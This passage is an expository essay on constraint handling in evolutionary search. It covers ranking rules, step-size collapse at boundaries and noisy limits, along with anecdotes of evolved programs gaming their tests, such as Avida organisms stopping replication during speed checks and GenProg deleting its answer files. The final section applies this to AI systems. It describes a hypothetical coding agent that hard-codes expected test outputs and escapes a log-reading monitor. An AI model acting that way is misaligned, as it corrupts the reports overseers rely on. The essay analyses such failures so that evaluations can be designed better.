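Takahama and Sakai relax the ranking with a tolerance, *ε*, instead of a random draw. Two candidates compete on the objective if their violations are equal or both at or below *ε*. Otherwise, the candidate with the smaller violation wins (Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues, 2018, *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems*). With *ε* at zero, this is feasibility-first ranking, and with *ε* at infinity, only the objective counts.

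With an *ε* of 0.2, the four candidates rank C, A, B, D. C counts as feasible and wins on cost. D remains last until *ε* reaches 3, whereas under stochastic ranking D can beat A in any comparison. The epsilon method thus favours candidates just outside the boundary, the kind that Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello found worth keeping.

Users normally shrink *ε* to zero during the run. In the gap example the violation peaks at 1, so with *ε* at 1 every point counts as feasible, and the search crosses the gap and continues to −500. When *ε* drops to zero, points with smaller violations win, and the search climbs back to 0. The method can recover from overshooting, but not from tightening *ε* too soon. If *ε* reached zero while the search was at 1,700, the search would return to 2,000.

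The method also needs a measure of how badly a candidate violates a constraint. If the constraint records only pass or fail, as 0 or 1, any *ε* below 1 gives feasibility-first ranking, and any *ε* of 1 or more turns the constraint off. Stochastic ranking can still give a candidate that fails such a test a 45% chance of being compared on the objective alone.

### When infeasible candidates help and when they hinder

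Theorists study these questions by bounding how many evaluations an algorithm needs as the problem grows. Large problems may still be manageable if that number grows polynomially, like a fixed power of the problem's size, but they soon become unsolvable in practice if it grows exponentially.

*A runtime analysis of evolutionary algorithms for constrained optimization problems* (Zhou and He, 2007) shows that raising the penalty weight greatly speeds up the search in some examples, while lowering it does so in others. In the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, the average time to find the best set ranges from polynomial to exponential, depending on the penalty weight.

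Later theorists analysed two simple problems and concluded that keeping infeasible candidates can help or hinder, depending on the shape of the problem. While and Hingston (2013), in *Usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search*, re-examined that analysis with new experiments and mathematics. They argue that keeping infeasible candidates mainly affects the probability of ever finding the best solution, not how the running time grows. The gap example fits their view, since a search at 2,000 under the strict ranking is permanently stuck rather than slow.

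The case for treating the violation as a second objective is stronger, at least for some classes of problem. *On Constrained Boolean Pareto Optimization* (Qian, Yu and Zhou, 2015) compares a penalty method with an algorithm that keeps every solution unless another is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. One of its problems is minimum cost coverage, for example finding the cheapest set of ambulance stations that together reach every town. The penalty method needs at least exponential time to find a good approximate solution, and the two-objective method is exponentially faster. A set of stations that misses some towns is infeasible, but it can be the cheapest way to reach that many towns, so the two-objective method keeps it and builds on it. For minimum matroid optimization, a class of problems solvable in polynomial time, the proven advantage is much smaller.

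*Runtime Analysis of Single- and Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms for Chance Constrained Optimization* (2021) proves that a simple algorithm that ranks every feasible solution above every infeasible one can need exponential time, even on a very restricted class of problems. The search gets trapped at feasible solutions that are better than their feasible neighbours of the same size, so letting infeasible candidates survive might not help it escape.

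Knowledge of the particular problem can also matter more than the ranking rule. He, Zhou and Yao prove in *A Comparison of GAs Penalizing Infeasible Solutions and Repairing Infeasible Solutions* that on two kinds of knapsack problem, repairing an overfull knapsack is more efficient than penalising it. Repair is easy in these problems because removing enough items always makes the knapsack feasible.

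### Does any ranking rule win throughout?

Papers that introduce a ranking rule usually report that it does well. *An Adaptive Tradeoff Model for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang and colleagues, 2007) switches between three ranking schemes at different stages of the search, and matches or beats stochastic ranking on 13 test functions. *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization* weighs differences in objective against differences in violation, giving neither automatic priority, and reports faster and more reliable convergence on two competition benchmark suites. These results are weak evidence that any one rule is best overall, because a rule's designers choose both the settings and the methods it is compared against.

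Ameca-Alducin and colleagues had no new rule to promote. They put penalties, feasibility-first ranking, the epsilon method and stochastic ranking into the same differential evolution algorithm and tested it on 14 functions. These were dynamic problems, in which the objective or the constraints change during the run. Different rules won on different measures:

- Feasibility-first ranking and the epsilon method had the lowest average error over the run. On one function their errors were both about 0.22, compared with 0.39 for stochastic ranking and 2.32 for penalties.
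- Stochastic ranking needed by far the fewest evaluations when it found the optimum, but it found it less reliably.
- Penalties were neither the fastest nor the best at avoiding violations, but they most often got very close to the optimum.

The strict rule's good results on error depend partly on how error was measured. The usual measure uses the best solution found so far, even if it is infeasible, and the lenient rules did better on it. Ameca-Alducin and colleagues wanted to know how well each rule handled constraints, so whenever the best solution was infeasible, they used the worst solution in the population instead.

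Some designers still strictly separate feasible from infeasible solutions. *Solving Highly Constrained Multi-Objective Decision Problems with the IMAP-IGS Preference-Guided Metaheuristic Framework* (2026) describes a system that gives every infeasible solution a score of 10, clearly below the score of any feasible one. The justification is that an infeasible solution isn't a valid decision, however small its violation. That is a good reason never to deliver one as the final answer, but not a reason to reject stochastic ranking, which also reports only feasible solutions at the end.

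Designers can't always let infeasible candidates win. Hellwig and Beyer call a constraint unrelaxable if the evaluator can't return a meaningful score for a candidate that breaks it. For example, a simulation may crash on an impossible design, leaving no objective value to rank it by.

Even where designers can choose between rules, they get little help from theory. Hellwig and Beyer list many features that could make constrained problems hard, including the size of the feasible region, whether it is in one piece, and whether the optimum lies on its boundary. They conclude that researchers have not settled which of these matter, even for a single type of algorithm. In practice, users have to try several rules on their own problem.

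## Search at the edge of the feasible region

Of the 13 standard test functions that Runarsson and Yao used, ten have their optimum on the boundary of the feasible region, and the best known solution to an eleventh lies very close to it. Only g08 and g12 have their optimum well inside. A search method therefore has to work well at the boundary, which is difficult because helpful mutations are rare there. A method that does will also find any gap between the written limit and the one the evaluator enforces.

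### Two meanings of boundary exploitation

"Boundary exploitation" can mean two things. In the first, a constraint is exact and active, so the best answer lies on the boundary and a search that ends there has succeeded. The 10 cm wooden beam, which bears exactly the stress that the wood can take, is the right answer to the problem. Some researchers have designed mutation and crossover operators to search near active constraints.

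The other meaning applies when the evaluator checks the constraint with a tolerance, with measurement error or through a stand-in test. The search then finds the edge of what passes the check. If the strength test allows stress 1% above the written limit, the lightest beam that passes is 9.95 cm deep and violates that limit.

The search behaves the same way whether a winner at the edge is a success or a violation, because it uses only the evaluator's results, which contain no information about where the written limit lies. Telling the two apart requires examining the evaluator.

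### Why step sizes shrink too early

Evolution strategies mutate a design by adding a random number to each variable, drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation is called the step size. Usually each candidate has its own step sizes, which mutate along with the design, so step sizes that produce good offspring spread through the population. This works well without constraints, because the search can take large steps early and small ones near the optimum.

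Kramer and Schwefel (2006), in *On three new approaches to handle constraints within evolution strategies*, show how this goes wrong at a boundary. One of their test problems can be read as a shopping problem. A buyer has 50,000 to spend on five goods, which cost 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 per unit, and wants as many units as possible:

maximise *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅

subject to 10*x*₁ + 11*x*₂ + 12*x*₃ + 13*x*₄ + 14*x*₅ ≤ 50,000, with no negative quantities

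The answer is 5,000 units of the cheapest good and nothing else. The search starts with 250 units of each good and can easily spend the rest of the budget. After that, it has to move along the budget limit by exchanging expensive goods for cheap ones.

This is hard because the total and the cost grow fastest in almost the same direction. The two directions are less than 7 degrees apart, so nearly every mutation that raises the total also raises the cost. Half of all mutations raise the total. How many of those stay within the budget depends on how large the steps are compared with the distance to the limit:

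| Distance to the budget limit | Mutations that raise the total and stay within budget |
|---|---|
| 3 step sizes | 50% |
| 1 step size | 34% |
| 0.1 step sizes | 4.5% |
| On the limit | 1.9% |

(These figures ignore the ban on negative quantities, which removes still more mutations near the optimum.)

Offspring with smaller step sizes succeed more often, so selection favours small steps. The search then moves slowly towards the limit until it is close relative to its new step size, and the steps shrink again. If the step size halved each time the search advanced ten of its current step lengths, the search could travel at most 20 of its original step lengths, however long it ran.

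Kramer and Schwefel ran an evolution strategy with 15 parents and 100 offspring 50 times, stopping each run when the improvement from one generation to the next fell below 10⁻¹². The runs ended with 4,772 units on average when the algorithm rejected infeasible candidates, and 4,559 when it used a penalty that grew over time. Spending the whole budget on equal quantities of all five goods would give 4,167 units. Rejection covered 73% of the distance from that baseline to 5,000, and the penalty covered 47%.

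Kramer's *Premature Convergence in Constrained Continuous Search Spaces* later used a simplified model of mutation to prove that the steps shrink too early for an algorithm with one parent and one child.

### Three ways to keep the steps large enough

Kramer and Schwefel tried three remedies. The simplest sets a minimum step size. A fixed minimum would keep the search from settling on the exact optimum, so the algorithm multiplies the minimum by a constant below one each time it has rejected a certain number of infeasible candidates.

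Their second remedy divides the population into two groups. Individuals in the first are selected by objective value alone, so that group drifts over the limit. Individuals in the second are selected mainly for meeting the constraints. Each child has one parent from each group and starts from the average of the two, so the search closes in on the boundary from both sides. In early versions the step sizes exploded, because each group gained by moving further from the other. Kramer and Schwefel fixed this partly by making the groups unequal in size, with 13 offspring in the first and 87 in the second.

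The third remedy changes the shape of the mutations. Ordinary mutations spread equally far on either side of each variable's current value, along the problem's axes. Here, an outer evolution strategy searches for a rotation of those axes that lets an inner strategy take long steps along the boundary and short steps across it.

| Method | Mean total | Worst total | Objective evaluations per run | Constraint checks per run |
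|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 4,772 | 4,610 | 51,000 | 97,000 |
| Growing penalty | 4,559 | 4,358 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Minimum step size | 5,000 | 5,000 | 80,000 | 770,000 |
| Two groups | 5,000 | 5,000 | 529,000 | 529,000 |
| Rotated mutations | 5,000 | 5,000 | 36 million | 150 million |

All three remedies solved the problem in every run, but they differ greatly in how much computation they need. The minimum step size needs little if constraints are quick to check, but it also needs the right settings. The version in the table multiplies the minimum by 0.7 after every 75 rejections. With a factor of 0.5 the average fell to 4,984, and with 0.3 it fell to 4,933, because the minimum step size dropped before the search had reached the optimum.

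These methods have a harder time finding the point nearest to the origin on or beyond a straight line. The objective's contours are circles, and the best feasible one touches the line at the optimum. As the search approaches that point, the angle between the contours and the line shrinks to zero, so successful mutations become rarer. Only the rotated mutations reached full precision. In two dimensions this hardly mattered in practice, since even plain rejection came within 0.001 of the optimal value of 2.

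### Resampling or projecting

Some evolution strategies adjust their step sizes by a rule instead of letting them evolve. The oldest such rule enlarges the steps when more than a fifth of mutations succeed and shrinks them when fewer do. The rule fails when the search is on a boundary and the angle is below 72 degrees, because fewer than a fifth of mutations then succeed and the rule shrinks the steps.

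A newer rule adjusts step size using the direction of recent steps rather than the success rate. It lengthens the steps when recent ones mostly point the same way, because fewer, longer steps could have covered the same distance, and shortens them when they point back and forth. *Analysis of a Repair Mechanism for the (1, λ)-ES* (Arnold, 2011) studies this rule on a linear objective with one linear constraint, which is about the simplest constrained problem there is. The objective can improve forever along the boundary, so the steps should keep growing. In the algorithm studied, one parent produces several offspring per generation, and the best of them replaces it.

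Arnold compared two treatments of infeasible offspring. Resampling draws replacements until one is feasible. Projection, a form of repair, moves the infeasible offspring to the nearest point on the boundary.

With resampling, the steps shrink whenever the angle is small enough, because a sideways step along the boundary then changes the objective very little. Selection only slightly favors steps in the right direction, so the search wanders back and forth and the rule shrinks the steps. With projection, about half of the offspring land on the boundary itself. Roughly half of those lie in the better direction and tend to be selected, so the selected steps mostly point the same way and the rule enlarges them.

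Even with projection, the steps can collapse if the rule's record of past steps fades too quickly. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how fast the record fades, and at 1 it contains only the latest step. By Arnold's formula, the highest safe value is about 0.5 with five offspring and 0.9 with ten, while with 20 offspring every value is safe. Test runs at an angle of one millionth of a radian agreed with the formula. With five offspring, the steps grew at 0.4 and collapsed at 0.6, and with ten they grew at 0.85 and collapsed at 0.95.

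The formula rests on approximations. Chotard, Auger and Hansen (2015), in *Markov Chain Analysis of Cumulative Step-size Adaptation on a Linear Constrained Problem*, analysed resampling without them. They prove that when the record contains only the latest step, the step size grows or shrinks exponentially in the long run, and their simulations of longer records largely agree with Arnold's work. They also show that if the rule is adjusted to enlarge steps readily enough, it no longer collapses at the boundary, but it moves away from the optimum on a simple problem without constraints, where it should converge.

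In both analyses, producing more offspring per generation helps the step size grow. It also brings the search closer to the constraint boundary, measured in step sizes, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good candidate just inside the boundary. Being this close is harmless as long as the constraint is exact.

Projection requires knowing where the boundary is, but its benefit can be large. *Analysis of the (μ/μ_I,λ)-σ-Self-Adaptation Evolution Strategy with Repair by Projection* (2018) finds that on a problem with a cone-shaped feasible region, the search eventually approaches the optimum as if it were solving a simple unconstrained problem. The algorithm in Arnold and Hansen's *A (1+1)-CMA-ES for constrained optimisation* needs less information. It estimates which direction the boundary lies in from the mutations that cross it, then shortens steps in that direction only,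 so the search can still take long steps along the boundary.

### Keeping candidates just outside the limit

A search can also approach the boundary from the infeasible side. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello reserved about 3% of survivors' places for infeasible candidates. *Infeasibility Driven Evolutionary Algorithm (IDEA) for Engineering Design Optimization* (Singh, Isaacs and colleagues, 2008) describes an algorithm based on this approach. It keeps a small share of infeasible candidates in the population throughout the run and breeds from them.

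The algorithm treats violation as an additional objective, calculated from how much each candidate violates the constraints relative to the rest of the population. In the earlier four-candidate example, A costs 10 and is feasible, C costs 6 with a violation of 0.1, and D costs 4 with a violation of 3. None of the three is better than another on both cost and violation, so all three rank at the top. B is also feasible but costs 12, so it ranks below A. Under feasibility-first ranking, B would have ranked above C and D.

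C and A can therefore breed from opposite sides of the boundary. Two feasible parents can reach the boundary only from the feasible side, and few of their mutations reach it when the feasible region is narrow.

Singh and colleagues report that their method converged faster than NSGA-II, a widely used multi-objective evolutionary algorithm, on a set of mathematical and engineering problems. Designers can also use the slightly infeasible candidates to see how much they would gain by relaxing a limit slightly. Deb, who had proposed the three feasibility-first rules, later helped to soften them. In *Balancing Survival of Feasible and Infeasible Solutions in Constraint Evolutionary Optimization Algorithms*, Lu, Deb and Singh (2018) added a parameter that lets some infeasible candidates survive. They report significant improvements on the standard test functions and on the welded beam. Users again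 have a parameter to set, although the algorithm can also adjust it during the run.

### When a variable leaves its range

Almost every search constrains each variable to a permitted range. Programmers often handle violations with a line of code that they never mention in their papers. Suppose a beam's depth must lie between 0 and 20 cm, and a mutation produces 21 cm. The program might reject the beam or give it a very bad score. It might also reset the depth to 20 cm (saturation) or wrap it around to 1 cm, as if the ends of the range were joined (toroidal correction).

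These choices matter more as the number of variables grows. If each variable independently leaves its range with probability *p*, a candidate with *n* variables needs correction with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 4.5%, 75% of candidates with 30 variables need correction, and 99% of those with 100 do.

Caraffini, Kononova and Corne (2019), in *Infeasibility and structural bias in Differential Evolution*, tested whether the correction affects where differential evolution searches. Their objective function returns a random number at every evaluation, so no place is better than any other. Over many runs, the best points found by an unbiased algorithm should be spread evenly over the space. They combined eight versions of differential evolution with three treatments of infeasible points (a fixed penalty, saturation and toroidal correction) and three population sizes, and ran each combination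 50 times with 30 variables.

Seven of the eight versions showed no clear bias under any treatment. In the eighth, which moves each candidate partly towards the current best, the final solutions clustered near the centre of the space with saturation and with toroidal correction, but not with the penalty. A designer who saw only the final solutions could easily have mistaken the centre for a promising region.

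Caraffini and colleagues judged the bias by eye and chose settings to keep corrections rare, so their results don't rule out bias in the other seven versions at more aggressive settings. In *The importance of being constrained*, Kononova (2022) reports that the treatment of out-of-range candidates also notably changes performance and population diversity. She concludes that an experiment isn't reproducible unless its description specifies that treatment.

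### A tolerance becomes part of the search space

On function g05, stochastic ranking's best value was 5126.497, just below the true minimum of 5126.498. This was possible because Runarsson and Yao had replaced each equality constraint with a pair of inequalities that allowed a very small deviation.

How much a tolerance is worth depends on the problem. For the wooden beam, the strength constraint is (10/*h*)² − 1 ≤ 0. If the evaluator accepts values up to *ε*, the shallowest beam that passes has a depth of 10/√(1 + *ε*), and its mass is about 30 − 15*ε* kg when *ε* is small. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore saves about 0.15 kg. The factor of 15 is the constraint's shadow price, the rate at which the objective improves as the limit loosens. (It also explains why a penalty weight of 10 was too low for the 9.9 cm beam. At the limit, each unit of violation saved 15 kg and cost only 10.)

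The gain on g05 was about 0.00002% of the objective value, which is too small to matter. The same tolerance on a constraint with a shadow price a million times higher would make the result look like a breakthrough. Similarly, a program that checks a mathematical condition only at selected points can accept a solution that violates it elsewhere. Checking the winning solution against the exact constraints after the search can catch such cases. Somebody evidently did this with an earlier genetic algorithm's solution to g04. Its value was close to the optimum, but Runarsson and Yao note that it violated two constraints.

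### A noisy limit and the cost of a safety margin

Random measurement error can do far more damage than a small tolerance. Suppose a firm has 100 engine designs and wants the most powerful one whose emissions do not exceed 1. The designs' actual emissions are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.2, and designs with higher emissions are more powerful. The firm knows each engine's power exactly. It measures each engine's emissions once, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.05, discards every engine that measures above 1, and picks the most powerful of the rest.

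On average, the test catches 45 of the 50 engines that break the limit and passes 45 of the 50 compliant ones, so it is right about 90% of the time. But every engine over the limit is more powerful than every compliant one, so the winner is compliant only if the test catches all 50. The probability of that is 0.3%, which is the product of Φ((*x* − 1)/0.05) over the 50 engines' actual emissions *x*, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The winner breaks the limit more than 99% of the time, and its actual emissions average 1.06.

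The firm can add a safety margin by accepting only engines that measure well below 1:

| Highest accepted measurement | Chance that the winner breaks the limit | Winner's average emissions | Compliant engines that pass, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.06 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 1.01 | 37 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.85 | 0.5% | 0.91 | 14 |

With a margin of one standard deviation, the winning engine still fails to comply two times in three. A margin of three standard deviations is fairly safe, but it rules out most of the compliant engines. The winner's emissions then average 0.91, while the best compliant engine emits just under 1, so the firm gives up whatever power the extra emissions would have provided.

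The right margin also depends on the number of candidates. With ten engines spread over the same range and no margin, the winner breaks the limit 40% of the time. With 1,000 engines, it breaks the limit 66% of the time even if the firm accepts nothing above 0.90, because a larger pool contains more engines that are far over the limit but get a lucky measurement. A margin that is adequate for a small search can therefore fail in a larger one.

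The example is a severe case because power always rises with emissions. If the two were unrelated, the most powerful engine to pass would break the limit only about 10% of the time, the same as any other engine that passed. Measurement error does the most harm when breaking the constraint improves the objective, and the same condition makes a constraint active.

Instead of widening the margin, the firm can measure more accurately. Averaging four measurements per engine halves the error. Without a margin, the winner would still break the limit 95% of the time, but accepting nothing above 0.95 would reduce this to 5%, and the winner's actual emissions would average 0.97. That is safer than a single measurement with a cutoff of 0.90 and sacrifices less power, but testing costs four times as much. Retesting only the winner is cheaper. An engine with actual emissions of 1.06 would pass a fresh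 test only 12% of the time. But if the firm retests the next engine on the list after each failure, it is again selecting for lucky measurements, and over-limit engines get many chances to pass.

All of this assumes that the errors are random and independent. If the instrument always reads low for one type of engine, repeating the measurement gives the same wrong answer, and a margin based on the random error may be far too small.

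## Digital organisms that passed a test without obeying its rule

Repeated measurements helped the firm in the engine example, but they don't help if candidates behave differently while being measured. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, had this problem when he tried to keep a population of self-copying programs from getting faster. A test checked the speed of every mutant, but the population got faster anyway. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes Ofria's account, along with those of other researchers whose evolutionary experiments had surprised them.

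### Programs that copy themselves

Ofria's programs ran in Avida, a software platform for studying evolution that Ofria helped develop. As Ofria and Wilke explain in *Avida*, each "organism" is a short program that copies itself one instruction at a time. Copying occasionally writes a random instruction in place of the right one, which produces a mutant. Space is limited, so a new organism usually replaces an existing one. Programs that copy themselves faster end up with more of the space, so nobody has to score the organisms or pick parents.

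Avida also runs an organism and its offspring faster if the organism completes a rewarded task, such as outputting the correct result of a logical operation on numbers it receives as inputs. Avida checks only the output, so different organisms may do the same task in very different ways.

Ofria was studying evolution at high mutation rates, where copying speed isn't the only thing that affects an organism's success. Caltech describes an experiment in which 12 pairs of organisms competed at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, higher rates shifted the advantage to the slower copier. The researchers attributed this to its code being more robust to mutations. To study this robustness separately, Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy any faster.

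### A speed test with the same inputs every time

Ofria set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and to measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population. This is the rejection method from the beam example, with the constraint

(mutant's replication rate) − (parent's replication rate) ≤ 0

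The constraint was active, since the most successful mutant that it allowed was one exactly as fast as its parent.

Replication rates stayed level for a while, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. Their measured rate was zero, which is no higher than any parent's, so the system kept them. In the main population, they received other numbers and replicated faster than their ancestors had.

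An apparently dead organism could pass because Ofria was studying harmful mutations, and deleting every mutant they had damaged would have interfered with the experiment. No test can determine in general whether a program that hasn't reproduced yet ever will. According to Ofria and Wilke, Avida's test environment runs an organism until it produces a viable offspring, and assumes it is dead if a time limit expires first, so a program that stalls until the limit gets the same result as a broken one.

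Ofria told the story to Discover (2005) 13 years before the collection appeared. In that version the organisms "stopped processing numbers" during the test, whereas in the collection's version they stopped replicating. An organism that only stopped doing tasks would have looked slow rather than dead. It would have passed either way, because the test removed only mutants that looked faster than their parents.

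### Random inputs and the final repair

Ofria then changed the test to draw its inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The successful organisms now used the random numbers to do rewarded tasks only some of the time.

For example, a program might do a task only when its first input was odd. It would then have a 50% chance of skipping the task during the test and looking no faster than its parent. In the main population, it would still do the task about half the time and gain speed from it. It had to pass only once, because the system tested organisms when they mutated and did not test exact copies of a successful mutant.

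More testing would have reduced the problem without removing it, because repeated tests catch large violations more reliably than small ones. If Ofria had tested each mutant ten times and deleted any that ever looked too fast, a program that did the task half the time would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. One that did the task 1% of the time would have had a 90% chance, although it would also have gained much less speed.

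Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms could no longer replicate slowly during the measurement and quickly afterwards, because the system now measured the replication that spread their code. This was possible because Avida records everything that happens in the population and, unlike a bridge that fails in use, a fast organism does no harm before it is deleted.

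### Why this needs no intention

Lehman and colleagues describe the organisms as in effect "playing dead" in front of a predator. It's a vivid way to describe the result, but nothing in the organisms had to represent the test or its purpose. The typical ancestor in Avida experiments is a program of about 50 instructions that can copy itself and do nothing else. Mutation and the deletion rule are enough to produce the result, as the four possible kinds of mutant show:

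| Mutant in the main population | Response to the test inputs | Measured rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than its parent | Replicates as usual | Above the parent's | Deleted |
| Faster than its parent | Stops | Zero | Stays and spreads |
| No faster | Replicates as usual | No higher than the parent's | Stays, with no advantage |
| No faster | Stops | Zero | Stays, with no advantage |

The test deletes only the faster mutants that don't stop at certain inputs. The faster mutants that remain all stop at those inputs, however rare they were to begin with. Stopping would have been useless without the test, but it became valuable because the test deleted the competitors that didn't stop.

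Mutation has to produce such a reaction at some point, but Avida makes this fairly easy because its standard instruction set can compare two stored numbers and its rewards already favour programs that read their inputs. The reaction may also put a program at very little disadvantage. Avida's numbers have 32 bits, so if the main environment draws them evenly, any particular number comes up about once in four billion draws, and a program that stops only at that number would almost never stop outside the test.

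The organisms could have evolved to stop replicating during tests before they evolved to replicate faster. A mutant that stopped during tests but otherwise replicated at the normal speed would have passed, and so would its descendants, however fast later mutations made them. This would explain why replication rates were level for a time and then rose. Ofria's account doesn't give the order of the mutations, so this order is a guess.

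The same reasoning applies to anything that selection acts on if candidates vary in how they respond to the test, offspring inherit the response, and breaking the rule is an advantage outside the test. Candidates that can plan might reach the same behaviour by planning it, but the behaviour alone doesn't show that they did.

### Empty lists and sleeping programs

Several other cases in the collection involve an incomplete check of a constraint. Some come from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. A user writes tests for the correct behaviour, and versions of the program that pass more tests have more offspring.

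Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order. The tests should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, a requirement that a human programmer would have taken for granted.

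In another project, the score included a limit on processor time, meant to stop programs from running out of control. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which stayed within the limit but never finished. Processor time was a stand-in for how long someone would have to wait, but a sleeping program adds to the wait without doing any computation.

A third project scored programs by how closely their output matched a correct answer stored in a text file. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code treated a missing file as a perfect match. Unlike in Ofria's case, the program gained no advantage over its peers, because the accidental deletion gave the whole population perfect scores. Selection could therefore no longer favor better programs.

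Lehman and colleagues describe the fixes for these three cases only in general terms. The researchers changed the scoring or prohibited certain behaviour, and eventually got programs that worked.

### Exploiting the limits of a simulator

A physics simulator has to enforce the laws of nature as constraints. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, made of many small cells, to move across simulated ground. Their simulator calculated positions in time steps. It saved computation by using longer steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable.

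The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their time steps became long. Cells move farther in a longer step, so the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them upwards to correct the error, and the robots used this free energy to move quickly across the ground by vibrating. Cheney and colleagues repaired the simulator by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how it calculated the time step.

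A robot's body affected how accurately the simulator checked it, which no one had intended. Selecting for speed therefore also selected for bodies that the simulator checked inaccurately.

Robert Feldt found a simpler fault in 1997 while evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller had to stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspicious. The controllers were producing forces so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero, which gave extremely violent landings the same score as perfectly gentle ones.

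No penalty weight or ranking rule can correct this, because the recorded violation is zero. The collection describes no repair, but it reports that the experience led Feldt to propose using evolution to search for software faults.

### Repairs that exposed another fault

Fixing a test once was often not enough. William Punch's team searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that physicists had supplied and carefully vetted. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next search found arrangements that broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

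Peter Krcah had similar trouble when evolving simulated creatures to jump. Krcah first scored the height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that didn't move. Krcah then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced tall poles with heavy tops, which scored nearly ten times higher than before without jumping. They kicked off and fell head first, swinging their feet into the air.

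Randomising the test only partly worked for Ofria, but it fully solved the problem in another experiment. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learned which objects were safe to eat. They presented food and poison in strict alternation, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. Presenting the objects in random order removed this pattern, so networks needed to learn which objects were safe in order to score well. In Ofria's experiment, random inputs removed a reliable sign of the test, but organisms still gained from breaking the rule, so any mutant that happened to look slow during the test could benefit afterwards.

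A suspiciously good result isn't always an exploit. Babak Hodjat tested a computing platform on a problem in which a program has to forward the right input signal, and it evolved solutions that the team thought had too few rules to work. Expecting to find a scoring error, they ran a solution on every possible case, and it was correct each time. The program relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules. Checking every case showed that this solution worked, but a physics simulator has far too many possible cases to check them all.

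### What anecdotes can establish

Lehman and colleagues gathered these stories by sending a request to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and selected 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people who submitted those 32 became co-authors.

The accounts are therefore first-hand, and some have further support. The collection cites papers published in 2010 and 2013 for the GenProg cases. Ofria's case has less support. The collection cites the research on high mutation rates that led to the experiment, but gives no figures for how many runs showed the effect, how long it took or how much faster the organisms became. The *Discover* article shows that Ofria was already telling much the same story in 2005, but it isn't an independent source.

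This is enough to show that the failure can happen, since each step of the mechanism follows from the one before and anyone with Avida could try to reproduce it. The collection can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned, and a researcher whose organisms stayed slow would have had no story to submit. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. That may well be true, but 32 selected stories are weak evidence for it.

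Other biases would make the problem look rarer than it is. Researchers usually fix a fault and publish only the final experiment, so most exploits never reach the literature. The collection also includes only exploits that somebody noticed. Ofria noticed because replication rates rose. A population that broke a rule without changing anything the researcher was watching would have produced no anecdote. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to measure how often they are surprised, but a survey would miss those cases too.

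## What these results predict for selection among AI systems

Selection rules use only scores and don't depend on what the candidates are. The failures seen with beams and self-copying programs should therefore recur when developers select among AI systems, as long as the parts correspond. These invented examples show how they might:

| Method | Candidate | Objective | Constraint | Evaluator of the constraint |
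|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | An answer | Helpfulness score | No false statements | A model that checks facts |
| Population-based training | A trained network | Benchmark score | Refuses harmful requests | A fixed set of test requests |
| Program search | A program | Speed | Correct output | A test suite |
| Agent search | An agent | Tasks completed | Leaves the tests alone | A monitor that reads logs |

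All four evaluators make mistakes, so a candidate's measured violation can differ from its actual one. A hidden violator is a candidate that breaks a constraint but is measured as feasible.

Safety can also be the objective. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built AI agents that search for training methods to reduce faults such as deception. Each agent proposes a method, trains a model with it for about 30 minutes and tries to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks. The constraint is that the model must largely keep its general capability, so the following predictions imply that capability would be at risk.

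### Prediction 1: Selection favours breaking a rule when the gain exceeds the penalty

This follows from the 9.9 cm beam, whose score gained more from the reduced mass than it lost to the penalty. With AI systems, the chance of detection also matters. Suppose a coding agent gains 8 points by writing the expected test outputs into its program instead of computing them. A monitor catches this 30% of the time, and the penalty is 20 points. The average penalty is then 6 points, so cheating still raises the agent's score by 2 points on average.

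Raising the penalty works only on violations that the evaluator detects. A penalty above 27 points would make the trick lower scores on average, but selection favours the programs with the highest individual scores, and the 70% of cheating programs that escape the monitor keep all 8 points.

Developers could test the prediction by repeating a search at several penalty weights. Detectable violators should become much rarer around the weight at which the penalty equals the gain. The prediction would be wrong if they were already rare far below that weight, even though the search kept producing them, or if they stayed common far above it.

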